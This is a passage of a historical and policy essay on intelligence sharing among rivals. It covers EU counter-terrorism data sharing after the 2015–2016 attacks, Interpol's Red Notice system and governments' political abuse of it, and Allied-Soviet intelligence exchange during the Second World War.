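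Legal rules also limited sharing. When a foreign service agreed that Belgium could pass on its classified intelligence, Belgian officials were unsure whether the consent covered all their agencies or only one. Originator control, which requires this consent, could therefore keep a warning from a police officer who needed it. Frontex, the EU's border agency, was barred from giving member states any personal data and could not search the Schengen Information System. Europol could search it, but only manually, and did so just 741 times in 2015.

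Language seems to have mattered less. The French and Belgian bureaus could discuss Abdeslam in French, and Schengen alerts use standard codes that need no translation. However, a code leaves out the explanation an officer might have added. The Belgian intelligence services urgently needed speakers of the suspects' languages, but this affected what they collected more than what they shared.

Reluctance to share is probably the easiest of these problems to fix, because a shock can reduce it within weeks. Hiring and training detectives takes years, and a government that suddenly shares everything gives existing detectives more to read in the meantime.

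### Repairs

After the Paris attacks, France and Belgium gave Europol 2.7 terabytes of data, including 9 million phone communications. It was the first time national investigators had practically handed part of a criminal inquiry to the agency. By 12 March 2016 its analysts had written 31 reports. Their work helped investigators reconstruct the Paris attacks, but it did not find the remaining attackers in time to stop the same network from bombing Brussels ten days later.

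Europol opened its European Counter Terrorism Centre on 1 January 2016 to make such help permanent. The centre shares information on foreign fighters, weapons and money, but cannot arrest anyone. At first its budget included no new posts, and it relied on staff whom Europol moved from other work or member states lent.

The European Parliament approved a law on passenger-name records in April 2016, nine years after the first proposal. Airlines collect these records, which include the passenger's name and route, when someone books a flight. Police can compare them with lists of suspects before a plane lands. Such checks would not have stopped Abdeslam, who was in a car. Dutch police could have learned from them that El Bakraoui was coming, but would still have needed a Belgian alert to know to arrest him. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice limited the use of such records for flights within the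 EU, mainly to cases where a country faces a genuine terrorist threat.

In early 2016 the French government told the Assemblée nationale that it also wanted France and Belgium to enter data in the Schengen system in the same way. The EU went further with a 2018 law that requires countries to enter alerts on people sought for terrorism, with some exceptions for security reasons. An alert can show that the person is involved in terrorism, and countries must tell Europol about matches linked to terrorism. Since March 2018 police have been able to search the system by fingerprint, which would make it harder for someone like Amri to hide behind a new name.

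In 2016 the intelligence services in the Counter Terrorism Group set up a joint platform in the Netherlands, where their officers work together and share a database. According to the Belgian inquiry, the group has followed the principle of "need to share" since then. No public figures show how often members still withhold information.

### What is still missing

In 2019 the EU decided to link its border, visa, asylum and police databases, so that an officer could search them together and find out when one person had used several names. The work has been much slower than planned. The Entry/Exit System, which records the faces and fingerprints of visitors from outside the EU, started only in October 2025, and the wider links were still incomplete at the end of that year.

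Even fully linked databases would not give an officer everything another country knows. Fenech and Pietrasanta wanted a round-the-clock Europol unit to replace the national SIRENE bureaus in handling matches. The EU did not adopt this, so an officer who needs an explanation still has to wait for a reply from the country that entered the alert. Most intelligence files are outside the linked databases because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The Belgian inquiry wanted a European intelligence service but acknowledged that this would require changing the treaties.

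National reforms have been uneven too. Comité R, the committee that oversees Belgium's intelligence services, examined what had become of the parliamentary inquiry's proposals in its *Enquête de contrôle relative au suivi des recommandations* (2022). The justice minister had counted 50 proposals for State Security, the civilian intelligence service. Five years after the inquiry, the minister listed 18 as finished, 20 as under way and one as planned, and did not plan to carry out the other 11.

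On 16 October 2023 Abdesalem Lassoued, a Tunisian whose asylum claim Belgium had rejected, shot dead two Swedish football supporters in Brussels. The Italian police had asked Belgium for information about him in July 2016, four months after the Brussels bombings, according to Comité R's *Rapport d'enquête relative à la position d'information de l'Organe de Coordination*. Tunisia had asked for his extradition in 2022, but nobody acted on the request after it reached the Brussels prosecutor's office, which was short of staff.

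## Interpol: police cooperation that includes rivals

The Tunisian police used Interpol, the International Criminal Police Organization, to confirm Anis Amri's identity for Germany in October 2016. Interpol has 196 member countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel, and its headquarters are in Lyon. It runs a communications network and databases, and each country's police decide what to do with the information they find there. Interpol itself cannot arrest anyone. Its alerts resemble the Schengen ones, but the countries exchanging them may not trust each other's courts.

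### Bureaus, network and databases

Every member country has a National Central Bureau run by its own police. Britain's is in Manchester and belongs to the National Crime Agency, according to Freedom for Eurasia, a human rights group. A detective in Leeds who needs help from Brazil asks the Manchester bureau, which contacts the Brazilian bureau.

The bureaus communicate over a secure network called I-24/7, which also lets them search Interpol's databases. Many countries have extended the network to airports and border posts, so an officer at a passport desk can search the databases directly.

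One of Interpol's most useful databases lists lost and stolen travel documents. Only the country that issued a passport can report it there. The database works only if officers check it. In March 2014, two men boarded Malaysia Airlines flight 370 with stolen European passports that were listed in the database. Malaysian immigration officers had not checked any passengers against it that year. The men were Iranians apparently hoping for asylum, and nobody has linked them to the plane's disappearance.

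A country looking for a wanted person can use a Red Notice or a diffusion. Interpol publishes a Red Notice at a member's request. It asks police in all member countries to find the person and arrest them pending extradition, but, as INTERPOL's *Red Notices* points out, it is not an arrest warrant. A national bureau sends a diffusion itself, to all members or only to those it chooses, according to INTERPOL's *About Notices*.

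The main practical difference between a Red Notice and a wanted-person diffusion is timing. Other countries cannot see a Red Notice until Interpol has approved it. A diffusion reaches the chosen bureaus by email immediately, with a warning that Interpol has not authorized it yet. It becomes searchable in the databases only after approval. A government that expects the reviewers to object therefore has a reason to prefer a diffusion.

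### From Beijing to a border check in Casablanca

Idris Hasan, a Uyghur from western China, left the country in 2012 and settled in Turkey. In July 2021 he flew to Morocco to catch a connecting flight to Amsterdam, where he hoped to get asylum. Police detained him at Casablanca airport because China had obtained a Red Notice against him, according to his account in *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'* (Tatlow, 2026).

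Under the procedure in INTERPOL's *Compliance and review*, a request like this one goes through the following steps:

1. The national bureau, in this case Beijing's, sends Interpol details that identify the person, along with information about the charge and the legal proceedings.
2. A review team in Lyon screens the request. Software flags possible problems, and the reviewers consider whether the country has just had a change of power, for example, or whether another country has recognized the person as a refugee.
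3. If they have doubts, they can ask the requesting bureau for more information. They can also ask another country why it refused to extradite the person.
4. If they approve the request, Interpol publishes the notice, informs every national bureau and makes it searchable.
5. A border officer checks the traveller's passport and finds the notice. The officer's own country then decides whether to arrest the traveller, question them or let them go.

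Interpol cancelled Hasan's notice in August 2021, apparently after receiving new information, but Morocco kept him in jail until 2025, for a total of 43 months. Cancelling a notice removes it from Interpol's databases, but it does not oblige any country to release the prisoner, and the government seeking extradition can continue to pursue it directly.

Interpol prefers to tell the story of Sean McGovern, a member of an Irish drug gang who was living openly enough in Dubai that the police knew he was there. The United Arab Emirates needed a Red Notice to arrest him. Ireland had never requested one, partly because it wanted to be sure that doing so would not oblige it to arrest people on other countries' notices. After almost two years of talks, Interpol published the notice on 10 October 2024, and Dubai police arrested McGovern within an hour. He was back in Dublin about six months later and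 has since pleaded guilty to directing a criminal organization.

### Article 3 and the people who enforce it

Article 3 of Interpol's constitution forbids it to take part in anything of a "political, military, religious or racial character", and Article 2 requires it to work in the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. These rules exclude requests over treason, but few governments make requests that are so openly political. They are more likely to accuse an opponent of fraud, which is a crime everywhere, and some opponents have committed it. Interpol's reviewers therefore consider who the person is and what was happening in the country at the time, as well as the charge.

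The review team, the Notices and Diffusions Task Force, dates from 2016. It has 45 staff to review an average of more than 10,000 Red Notices a year, according to Freedom House figures in Red Notice Monitor's *Reform on paper*. That is about one notice per person per working day, not counting diffusions or rechecks of old notices.

Anyone who thinks Interpol holds data on them can write to the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files. The General Assembly, in which all members have a vote, elects the commission. One of its two chambers supervises Interpol's handling of personal data, and the other decides whether to let people see their files or have them deleted. The commission is supposed to answer requests for access within four months and requests for deletion within nine. It often misses both deadlines, according to ECBA's *Safeguarding INTERPOL's Systems* (2026), a set of reform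 proposals by European defence lawyers.

The commission's reports come out about a year late, so the latest full figures are for 2024. Interpol issued 15,548 Red Notices that year, the most ever, according to Red Notice Monitor's *Increasing number of Interpol Red Notices issued*. The task force refused or cancelled 2,462 notices and diffusions, up from 1,598 in 2023. NGM's *Deleted or cancelled Interpol notices and diffusions in 2024* attributes only 111 of these to breaches of Article 2 and 194 to breaches of Article 3, with the other 2,157 breaking other rules.

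The commission received a record 2,586 admissible requests, according to Estlund Law's *INTERPOL’s CCF Annual Activity Report for 2024*, although some people were only asking whether they had a file. Disclose's *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world’s most repressive regimes* reports that at least 322 complainants had their files removed. Only 40% of the data the commission examined complied with the rules, up from 26% in 2022, according to Grossman Young's *Breaking Down the Latest News from INTERPOL’s CCF*.

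Yaron Gottlieb, who heads the task force, says only about 5% of Red Notice requests break the rules. This is compatible with the commission's much worse figure, because people tend to complain when they have a good case and can pay a lawyer. But neither figure shows how many of the roughly 86,000 Red Notices in circulation are abusive. Interpol makes fewer than 10% of them public, so many people learn they are wanted only when an officer stops them.

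### How governments misuse the system

Igor Pestrikov was a major shareholder in a Russian magnesium company that the government wanted to nationalize. In June 2022 the authorities accused him of helping to misappropriate funds. He fled to France, and Russia sent out a diffusion for him. The commission took seven months to decide his complaint and removed the diffusion in April 2024 because it found the case mostly political. By then he had been unable to leave France for nearly two years, according to Disclose's *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol*. Eugene Lavrenchuk, a Ukrainian opera director whom Russia accused of fraud, spent 35 days in an Italian jail in 2021 and 2022 because of another diffusion.

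Bahrain used a Red Notice against Hakeem al-Araibi, a footballer whom Australia had accepted as a refugee. Thai police arrested him in Bangkok in November 2018 when he arrived for his honeymoon. Australia's Interpol bureau had told Thailand he was coming, because the immigration department had not told the police that he was a refugee. Interpol cancelled the notice within days, but Thailand held him for more than two months. Freedom House named Kuwait among the governments that pursued opponents through Interpol in 2025.

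A government can also use a notice to bargain with the person it names. The Irish Times' *Interpol being misused by China to target dissidents and others* (2025) describes calls in which a Chinese official promised a businessman in France, identified as H, to drop the prosecution and cancel the Red Notice if he came home. H stayed, and in July 2021 a court in Bordeaux refused to extradite him. If the official could cancel the notice in exchange for H's return, China was using it partly to pressure him.

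Some governments avoid the reviewers. After the failed coup of 2016, Turkey reported tens of thousands of its citizens' passports as lost or stolen, which could strand their owners at a border without any accusation against them. In August 2024, police stopped the opposition figure Veronika Tsepkalo as she tried to cross between Albania and Greece in a car that Belarus had reported as stolen. Interpol later removed 83 vehicles linked to Belarus from its database.

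Russian police have also written directly to police in other countries. In February 2023 they asked Germany and Armenia for information about Armen Aramyan without mentioning that he was a journalist in exile. The Turkish bureau gave them detailed information about Lyubov Sobol, an ally of the late Alexei Navalny, and Gleb Karakulov, a defector from President Putin's security service. These requests did not require an arrest at a border, so the targets might never have found out about them if a whistleblower had not leaked the messages.

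Democracies misuse Interpol too, though less often. Japan's Red Notice against the anti-whaling activist Paul Watson stayed in force for 13 years before Interpol acknowledged in 2025 that the case had political elements.

### The extra checks on Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Britain and the other Five Eyes countries asked Interpol to suspend Russian access to its systems. On 10 March Interpol announced stricter checks instead. Headquarters now had to approve each Russian diffusion before it went to other countries. Three months later, according to Disclose, Interpol extended the checks to all emails from Russian police officers.

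The checks stopped some flagrant abuse. Between January and April 2024, Interpol blocked 14 Russian requests, including seven for the prosecutor and judges of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Putin a year earlier.

Much of what we know about the rest comes from thousands of internal files that a whistleblower gave to the BBC and the French investigative outlet Disclose. 5SAH's *Ben Keith provides insight on Russia's misuse of Interpol's wanted list* (2026) reproduces the BBC's January 2026 report. According to Red Notice Monitor, the files show that Interpol still approved about 90% of Russian requests after 2022. Nearly half of the 194 Russian files that the commission reviewed in 2024 broke the rules.

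The gap between these figures is a poor measure of how common Interpol's mistakes are, although Red Notice Monitor, a blog by barristers who represent people in such cases, calls it the clearest available measure of those mistakes. Russia had 4,817 Red Notices and 5,240 wanted-person diffusions in circulation in September 2024, so the files that the commission faulted amounted to only about 1% of that total. The real share is certainly higher, since many targets don't know that they are wanted, but nobody knows whether it is 5% or 50%.

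Rhys Davies, one of the blog's authors, told a committee of the UK Parliament that Russia had historically issued something like 40% or 45% of all Red Notices, but its share in the same leaked counts is about 6%. Davies may have been thinking of the small number of notices that are public, and he offered to send the committee exact figures.

JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents* (2026) includes Interpol's reply that some of the accusations were factually wrong or based on a misunderstanding of its system. But in internal memos from January 2025, Interpol's own staff described "flagrant violations" by Russia, including messages about people whose notices Interpol had already rejected, and called Turkey's requests a continuing challenge. In April 2025 six countries were under special measures, including Russia, Belarus and Syria, but Turkey was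 not.

Interpol has since relaxed the checks on Russia, though Disclose's two articles differ on whether it eased or lifted them. Charlie Magri, a lawyer who used to work at Interpol, told Tatlow in December 2026 that they might have been at least partly lifted, and even specialists aren't sure. Interpol won't say, and its spokesperson argued that confidentiality encourages the country concerned to cooperate and keeps the process from becoming political. That may be true, but it also makes it hard for lawyers and judges to find out whether Interpol itself distrusts the country behind a notice.

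### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

*INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute* (Bromund, Magri and Grossman, 2026) reports that the General Assembly changed both Interpol's data rules and the commission's statute at its November 2025 meeting in Marrakech. The commission opened an online portal for complaints in March 2026, and in July Interpol invited civil society groups to contribute to a further review of the statute. These changes may make complaints easier to handle, but they do little for people who don't know they have grounds to complain. According to EIN's *Limited awareness of Red Notice abuse poses serious risks*, a British parliamentary inquiry found that neither Interpol nor the Home Office had any way to warn at-risk people that a hostile government had obtained a notice against them.

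Other changes give members more power over individuals. On 1 December 2026 the General Assembly, meeting in Hong Kong, voted unanimously to make the Silver Notice permanent, according to INTERPOL (2026). Countries use it to request information about assets linked to crime. The barrister Ben Keith told Tatlow that it would help police trace stolen money, but that it gets fewer checks than a Red Notice and is harder to remove. A bank that learns of a notice may close the person's account, and the person could be bankrupt before the commission decides.

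Bromund and his co-authors also oppose a new agreement on Interpol's privileges and immunities. In *The Need to Reject Interpol’s Privileges and Immunities Agreement* (2026), they argue that it would help autocratic governments persecute people who have taken refuge abroad.

### Why rivals stay in

Because police alerts rarely expose a secret source, a rival can do little harm with one to the country that sent it. In the repeated game described earlier, this reduces T, the payoff from cheating. If T for the rivals falls from 6 to 3 and the other payoffs stay the same, the weight they must put on the future to keep cooperating drops from 0.8 to 0.5.

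Members also decide what legal effect a notice has at home, so a government can ignore its rivals' requests and risks little by letting them send some. The United States does not consider a Red Notice alone enough to justify an arrest, but the United Arab Emirates does. In March 2025 Kenya detained the Sudanese opposition politician Yassir Arman at Nairobi airport on a Sudanese notice, recognized within a day that it was political, and released him.

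In return, it gets help against criminals whom nearly every government wants to catch. Police arrested 85 people on Red Notices during a six-month operation across 17 countries, according to INTERPOL's *International fugitive hunt leads to 85 arrests* (2025). American and Chinese police, whose direct cooperation depends heavily on politics, can still use Interpol to pursue an ordinary killer. The Silver Notice vote was unanimous, presumably because every government wants to recover money that criminals have moved abroad.

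Cooperation also survives so much cheating because the main victims cannot retaliate. A state can withhold intelligence from an ally that leaks its secrets, but when Russia misuses a diffusion, the person harmed most is someone like Pestrikov, who has no intelligence to withhold. France loses very little, so it has little reason to stop cooperating with Russia against ordinary crime.

### Should Interpol suspend persistent abusers?

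Red Notice Monitor reports Keith's argument that countries that significantly and persistently abuse notices should temporarily lose access to the system. Interpol's rules presume that members send requests in good faith, and he and Davies think the record of the worst offenders makes this presumption impossible to defend. A suspension would also shift to the abusive government part of the burden that now falls on its targets. Interpol can already suspend a national bureau's right to request notices, although a long suspension needs the approval of its Executive Committee.

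Jürgen Stock, then Interpol's secretary general, defended the existing system in a 2023 Euronews article, calling Interpol a trusted platform in a fragmented world. He wrote that of 23,716 alerts in 2021, Interpol refused or cancelled only 483 for political or human rights reasons. But that figure includes only the abuses Interpol noticed, so it would have been lower if the reviewers had been less careful.

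The better argument for keeping governments that abuse Interpol as members is that they also report real murderers and can help find other countries' fugitives. If Russia left, police in Paris might not learn that a man at the passport desk had killed someone in Moscow, and a French suspect could hide more easily in Russia. Expelled governments could still pursue dissidents through direct requests to other countries, which Interpol would not review.

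Suspensions could also become political. In August 2026 Turkey requested a Red Notice for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and in October Britain reportedly asked Interpol to reject any Argentine requests over an oil project near the Falkland Islands, according to Sanguinetti (2026), in *Argentina seeks INTERPOL action linked to Falklands Sea Lion project*. If members could easily suspend one another, each side in such a dispute would probably seek votes to suspend the other.

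A partial suspension would avoid some of these problems. Interpol could stop a country that persistently abuses the system from sending wanted-person requests and messages about individuals, while still letting its police search the databases and respond to other countries. If Interpol did this to Russia, some genuine Russian fugitives would escape, and Russia might stop answering foreign requests in protest. The suspension is probably still justified for a country that keeps sending messages about people whose notices Interpol has already rejected, at least until Interpol has enough reviewers to examine that country's requests properly.

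## Intelligence exchanged between the Western Allies and the Soviet Union, 1941–1945

Between 1941 and 1945, Britain and the United States gave the Soviet Union intelligence that, unlike most information shared through Interpol, could have done them serious harm if it had leaked. The Soviet Union gave them some intelligence in return.

Germany and the Soviet Union were partners until Germany invaded on 22 June 1941. British intelligence had regarded the Soviet Union as an enemy since 1917, but Britain now needed the Red Army to hold out, because otherwise Hitler could turn his whole strength westward. Rivals have rarely faced a stronger common threat, so if a shared enemy can lead rivals to exchange intelligence, it should have done so here.

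The main history, Bradley Smith's *Sharing Secrets with Stalin* (1996), argues that none of the three allies could produce all the intelligence it needed, so they had to share some of their most sensitive secrets. Earlier writers had mostly assumed that everything flowed to Moscow, according to a Publishers Weekly review of the book. Some still do. The historian Tim Bouverie told the podcast SpyCast (2026) that, as far as he was aware, Stalin shared "very little to none". Smith could not examine Russian archives, so he knew much more about what the Soviets received than about what they did with it.

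### The military missions in Moscow

Britain wrote the instructions for its military mission to the Soviet Union two days after Germany invaded. The mission's army officers dealt with a Red Army office called the Otdel, which kept foreigners away from the Soviet general staff. *'They treat us with scant respect'* (Folly, 2021), a study of the mission's records, shows that the two sides met regularly to compare what they knew about the German order of battle (which units were where and how strong they were). The Soviets also provided samples of captured German weapons and intelligence on Japanese forces, but they said very little about their own plans, reserves and dispositions.

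At the end of 1942 the head of the mission, Rear-Admiral Geoffrey Miles, reported that Soviet officers usually answered questions about the enemy. But he also complained about visas, censored mail and bad manners. His readers in London paid more attention to the complaints, and "one-way traffic" became a slogan there. In February 1943 the chiefs of staff decided to bargain so that Britain would get something in return for what it gave.

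The new policy lasted about eight months. Miles's successor, General Giffard Martel, had a lively talk with Stalin and visited the front, but afterwards he mostly had to deal with the Otdel again, which he considered beneath him. In the autumn Alan Brooke, the head of the British Army, told him that good relations mattered more than better information.

Britain had very little to bargain with. It could threaten to send less intelligence, but doing so would have hurt the Soviet army, which was fighting most of the German forces. Churchill suggested that British personnel in northern Russia make a show of packing so that the Soviets would fear for their supply convoys, but the chiefs of staff refused because they needed the men there. In the repeated game, the threat of withholding intelligence keeps partners cooperating, but Britain could make little use of it because it was likely to go on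 sharing anyway.

The Soviets had their own idea of a fair exchange. General Nikolai Dubinin, who headed the Otdel, said it was the fighting that was one-sided. In Sims's terms this was a complex barter, in which part of what Moscow gave for intelligence was its soldiers' lives. The British didn't want equality either, since they were unwilling to tell the Soviets as much about British forces and operations as they asked about Soviet ones.

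### Broken German ciphers and a spy who did not exist

British codebreakers at Bletchley Park were reading many of the radio messages that German forces enciphered on the Enigma machine. On 24 June 1941 Stewart Menzies, the head of MI6, asked Churchill whether to send Stalin summaries of the messages about the eastern front. Churchill agreed, "providing no risks are run", according to Gilbert (2011), his official biographer.

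The British told the Soviets that they had a well-placed source in Berlin who occasionally saw operational plans. Menzies then had to make the intelligence look as if it came from this invented source. In mid-July, for instance, Bletchley decrypted German plans for operations around Smolensk on the 16th. No spy could have obtained them so quickly, so Menzies refused to send them unaltered, and the War Office mixed the gist with other material. He also withheld detailed identifications of German units, in case the Soviets wondered how one man could know so much. An officer at the British mission took the disguised reports to Soviet military intelligence.

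Britain had two main reasons for the disguise. It expected the Red Army to lose quickly, in which case the Germans might have captured whatever London had sent. It also believed that German intelligence had penetrated Soviet security. Richard Aldrich's history *GCHQ* explains that the Germans could read many Soviet military messages, which Bletchley knew because they reported their successes to Berlin in an Enigma cipher it had broken. If Moscow had repeated a German order word for word to a front commander, the Germans might have realized that someone was reading their messages.

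The disguise also made it hard to warn the Soviets that their ciphers were insecure. Gilbert says Britain told them in July 1941 that the Germans were reading some Soviet air force and naval signals. A year later Bletchley decided to give them fuller details, which its liaison officer, Edward Crankshaw, delivered in Moscow in August 1942. But he could only hint at the best evidence, which came from Enigma, and without proof the Soviets did not believe him.

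An earlier British visitor, Squadron Leader G.R. Scott-Farnie, had found that the Soviets valued captured documents highly and thought little of information that came without them. He compared their way of trading to a horse dealer's. Bletchley gave Crankshaw German documents to swap.

The exchange between codebreakers declined from early 1943. Crankshaw came home that February and never went back. Bletchley's director would continue the exchange only if Britain clearly gained from it, and the Soviets, who had just won at Stalingrad, seemed to feel they no longer needed the help. Gilbert nevertheless says that Moscow benefited from Enigma until the end of the war. Both accounts may be right, because Aldrich describes technical contacts between codebreakers and Gilbert describes warnings sent on Churchill's orders. But Gilbert's dated examples of help to Moscow stop in the summer of 1943.

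The naval exchange lasted longer. A small British listening party at Polyarnoe, near Murmansk, worked with the Soviets on low-level German naval signals until December 1944 and learned a good deal about the battleship *Tirpitz*. Both countries wanted the convoys to arrive, and neither had to reveal much to the other.

The effect of the disguised reports is harder to judge. Gilbert writes that Soviet commanders acted on every one, but he cites no Soviet records. In September 1941 Britain sent nine warnings within five days about the coming assault on Moscow, yet in early October the Germans surrounded several Soviet armies west of the city and took hundreds of thousands of prisoners. Stalin's commanders may not have believed the warnings, or may not have been able to move their troops in time. The evidence is better for a small case in November 1942, when Churchill warned Stalin of a German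 plan to bomb the oil installations at Baku. Stalin thanked him and said he was taking measures.

### What Moscow learned before Kursk

In the spring of 1943 the Soviet front bulged westward around Kursk. The Germans planned to cut off the bulge with attacks from the north and south, codenamed Citadel. The following dates come mainly from Weapons and Warfare's *Germany Army in the East Late 1942 Mid 1943 Part III* (2021), which draws on the British official history.

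| 1943 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Third week of March | Bletchley reads German air force messages that suggest preparations near Kharkov |
| 8 April | Marshal Zhukov proposes that the Red Army let the Germans attack first |
| 12 April | Stalin agrees |
| 13 April | The name "Citadel" first appears in a message that Bletchley decrypts |
| 25 April | Bletchley decrypts a long message about the plan, signed by Field Marshal von Weichs |
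| 7 May | A stolen translation of that message reaches the Soviet leadership |
| 2 July | Moscow tells its commanders to expect the attack between 3 and 6 July |
| 5 July | The Germans attack |

Britain officially sent the Soviets the substance of the Weichs message, including what the Germans knew about Soviet forces near Kursk, along with estimates of German strength. Gilbert says Churchill made sure this happened about two months before the battle. Britain presumably disguised the source, as usual.

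The stolen version was the text of the message itself. John Cairncross worked in the part of Bletchley that turned decrypts into reports. The National Archives' *Confessions from the Cambridge Five* describes an interview in which he admitted that he had been a Soviet agent since 1936. One post-Soviet account says he gave the message to Kim Philby, who passed it to the head of Soviet intelligence in London. That route is doubtful, since Aldrich says Cairncross did not know that Philby was also a Soviet agent.

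The Soviets therefore got much the same facts twice, once from a supposed spy in Berlin and once with stolen decrypts as proof. Aldrich thinks that Moscow took the decrypts more seriously because they were stolen, and that Stalin would have distrusted the same material if Britain had handed it over willingly. This is plausible, but Moscow could distrust stolen material too. During 1943, Soviet intelligence headquarters came to suspect that Philby and his friends were really working for the British.

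Neither version of the Weichs message can have decided how the Red Army fought at Kursk, because Stalin had chosen to wait for the German attack 13 days before Bletchley decrypted the message and 25 days before the stolen copy arrived. British reports from March may have influenced him, but so could his own scouts, partisans and radio interception. A post-Soviet history also credits Cairncross with supplying details of the new German Tiger tank, but the Red Army had already captured several Tigers and spent the last week of April firing at them to test what could penetrate their armour.

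Moscow's last warning to its commanders probably relied little on British intelligence. It went out no more than about 15 hours after Hitler gave his generals their final orders on 1 July. The Soviets may have noticed a sudden increase in German radio traffic, which they could have done without reading the messages. Their intelligence was far from perfect, as they had also sent out a false alarm on 20 May.

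Stronger claims for Cairncross have circulated for years, but they are disputed. A letter to The New York Review of Books challenged Noel Annan's assertion that two pieces of information from Cairncross had enabled the Soviets to win the Battle of Kursk. The historian Ben Wheatley, interviewed in History Answers' *Win a copy of The Panzers of Prokhorovka*, calls the role of British intelligence a myth. In MI5 files released in January 2025, Cairncross first named Kharkov as the battle he had helped to win, according to Sigint Historian's *More Detail on Cairncross at Bletchley Park* (2025). This is another reason for caution, although he may only have been thinking of a later stage of the same campaign, since the Red Army retook Kharkov in August 1943.

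British intelligence, whether shared officially or stolen, probably confirmed a decision that Stalin had already made and helped his staff prepare for the battle. This was useful because a commander who is sure where the enemy will attack can put more guns there, but it was far from enough to win the battle.

### Soviet agents in British aircraft

The Special Operations Executive (SOE), which organized sabotage in occupied Europe, signed an agreement with the NKVD on 30 September 1941. *The New Research Regarding Cooperation Between S.O.E* (Zidaru, 2020) explains that the British hoped the Soviet network of European communists would carry out sabotage. The NKVD had little interest in sabotage so far from the front, but it wanted to reach its informants in western Europe, and Britain had aircraft that could get there.

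SOE called the Soviet agents Pickaxes. Thirty-four of them came to Britain on the Arctic convoys, according to the publisher's description of *Churchill and Stalin's Secret Agents*. The British gave them false identities, trained them at country houses and arranged to drop them by parachute. The NKVD never told SOE what the agents' orders were. Britain was helping a rival place spies in countries that Britain hoped would be friendly after the war.

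In December 1942 SOE decided to stop sending Pickaxes into allied countries with governments in exile in London. This and other delays nearly ended the cooperation in 1943. On 15 September 1944 Colonel Ivan Chichaev, who ran the NKVD mission in London, announced that no more agents would come. He gave no reason, but the Allies had liberated Paris and Brussels in the previous few weeks, and Moscow may no longer have needed the flights.

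The British gained little from working with the NKVD, which turned down proposals for joint work in Romania, Istanbul and elsewhere. In 1942 the Foreign Office acknowledged that the collaboration had produced few practical results. SOE's representative in Moscow had been told he could threaten to leave, but he did not because he thought the threat would have no effect and only the British would lose by it.

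Cooperation between Britain and the Soviet Union seems to have gone better in Iran, which they had jointly occupied, and in Afghanistan. Donal O'Sullivan's *Dealing with the Devil* describes a double agent they ran together in Iran and an Indian agent in Kabul, Bhagat Ram, whom the NKVD offered to share with the British. In both places, each country could work against German spies directly, but not easily without the other noticing.

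### The exchange of missions that Roosevelt stopped

On 27 December 1943 William Donovan, head of the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence agency, visited the NKVD in Moscow. He offered to exchange intelligence and described how the OSS sent agents into enemy territory. CIA's *Memoranda for the President* reproduces the record of the conversation.

General Pavel Fitin, the head of Soviet foreign intelligence, suggested using the link for something close to deconfliction. If Soviet agents planned to sabotage a German factory or railway, he said, the Americans should know, so that they did not interfere by accident. Fitin then asked whether Donovan had come to Moscow only to make his offer, and Donovan said he had. Donovan had already said he would welcome a Soviet officer in Washington, and the two men agreed that an OSS officer would join the American military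 mission in Moscow.

FBI director J. Edgar Hoover warned the White House against letting NKVD officers set up in Washington, particularly in an election year. Donovan replied that Soviet spies were already there under the protection of the embassy, while the new officers would work openly. He was right about the spies. By 15 March 1944 he had assembled a staff and shipped equipment to Moscow, but that day Roosevelt's chief of staff, Admiral William Leahy, recorded that an exchange of missions was "not appropriate".

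The two agencies went on exchanging papers through General John Deane, who headed the American mission. The OSS sent dozens each of field reports, research studies and captured German documents. It also put Soviet questions to German intelligence officers who had defected in Turkey, and sent back edited versions of their answers. Donovan noticed that the questions were valuable in themselves, because they showed what the Soviets were looking for and how they worked.

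In return, the OSS got a 43-page paper on Bulgaria that added little to what it knew, a list of German industrial targets, some unhelpful answers about sabotage, and data on German poison gas plants. The CIA's editors called the exchange "somewhat ill balanced". The Americans were partly to blame, since they had asked for everything the Soviets could provide on Bulgaria and had worded their questions about sabotage too cautiously.

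The channel also helped prevent quarrels. In September 1944 a German envoy's agent told the OSS that if the Allies let German troops retreat to the Danube, Germany would use them against the Soviets. The OSS told Moscow, and Fitin was grateful. Later that month the Soviets ordered an OSS team out of Bulgaria, and Fitin had the order withdrawn after Deane complained. Donovan then gave Fitin the lists he had requested of OSS staff in Bulgaria and Romania, where Fitin's service would soon be hunting American agents.

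### What they hid and what they stole

All three governments continued to spy, or try to spy, on one another. According to the British official history, Churchill stopped work on Soviet ciphers in June 1941, but Aldrich says it never stopped completely. That October, intelligence chiefs discussed expanding a station in India that handled Russian material. Codebreakers in London later read messages of the Comintern, Moscow's organization of foreign communist parties, and found mostly that its members were fighting Germany.

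In February 1943 the US Army began to study Soviet diplomatic telegrams at Arlington Hall in Virginia. The project, later called Venona, produced no important readable messages until after the war, and even those had large gaps. The Wilson Center's *Venona USA GRU* reproduces a May 1942 message from Soviet military intelligence in which one cover name is followed by 64 code groups that nobody could recover.

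The Soviets stole much more than the British and Americans did. Cairncross saw early British papers on the atomic bomb while working for a minister, Lord Hankey. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Britain and the United States never offered the Soviets any of this. When President Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin already knew about the programme. Duncan Lee, a lawyer on Donovan's staff, was also a Soviet source, according to the Venona messages and a former Soviet courier, although Lee always denied it.

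Cairncross and other spies had told Soviet intelligence that Bletchley was reading German ciphers, so the story about the man in Berlin could hide the secret only from the Germans. The Soviets also had good reason to keep it from them.

Theft may have made the official exchange less valuable to Moscow, which had less reason to offer anything in return for intelligence its spies could steal. But the spies could not replace the exchange entirely. They could not fly the Soviet agents known as Pickaxes to France, and a stolen decrypt could take 12 days to arrive.

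### How much it mattered and how it ended

Nobody has a reliable total for the intelligence the three allies shared. Smith and Folly make a good case that the exchange about German forces was regular and useful to both sides, and that British officers underrated it partly because they hated living in Moscow. The British and Soviets also shared some codebreaking material. After Soviet forces captured a naval Enigma machine and a German air force code in June 1943, Churchill sent experts to discuss how to use them, and the British later gave the Soviets another captured machine with instructions.

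The two sides shared what they knew about Germany but mostly hid their own plans, methods and weapons from each other, even though their common enemy had killed millions of Soviet citizens. It is hard to name a battle that would clearly have had a different winner without the exchange. The convoys and the *Tirpitz* probably show its value better than Kursk, because the two navies were working together and could use the intelligence at once.

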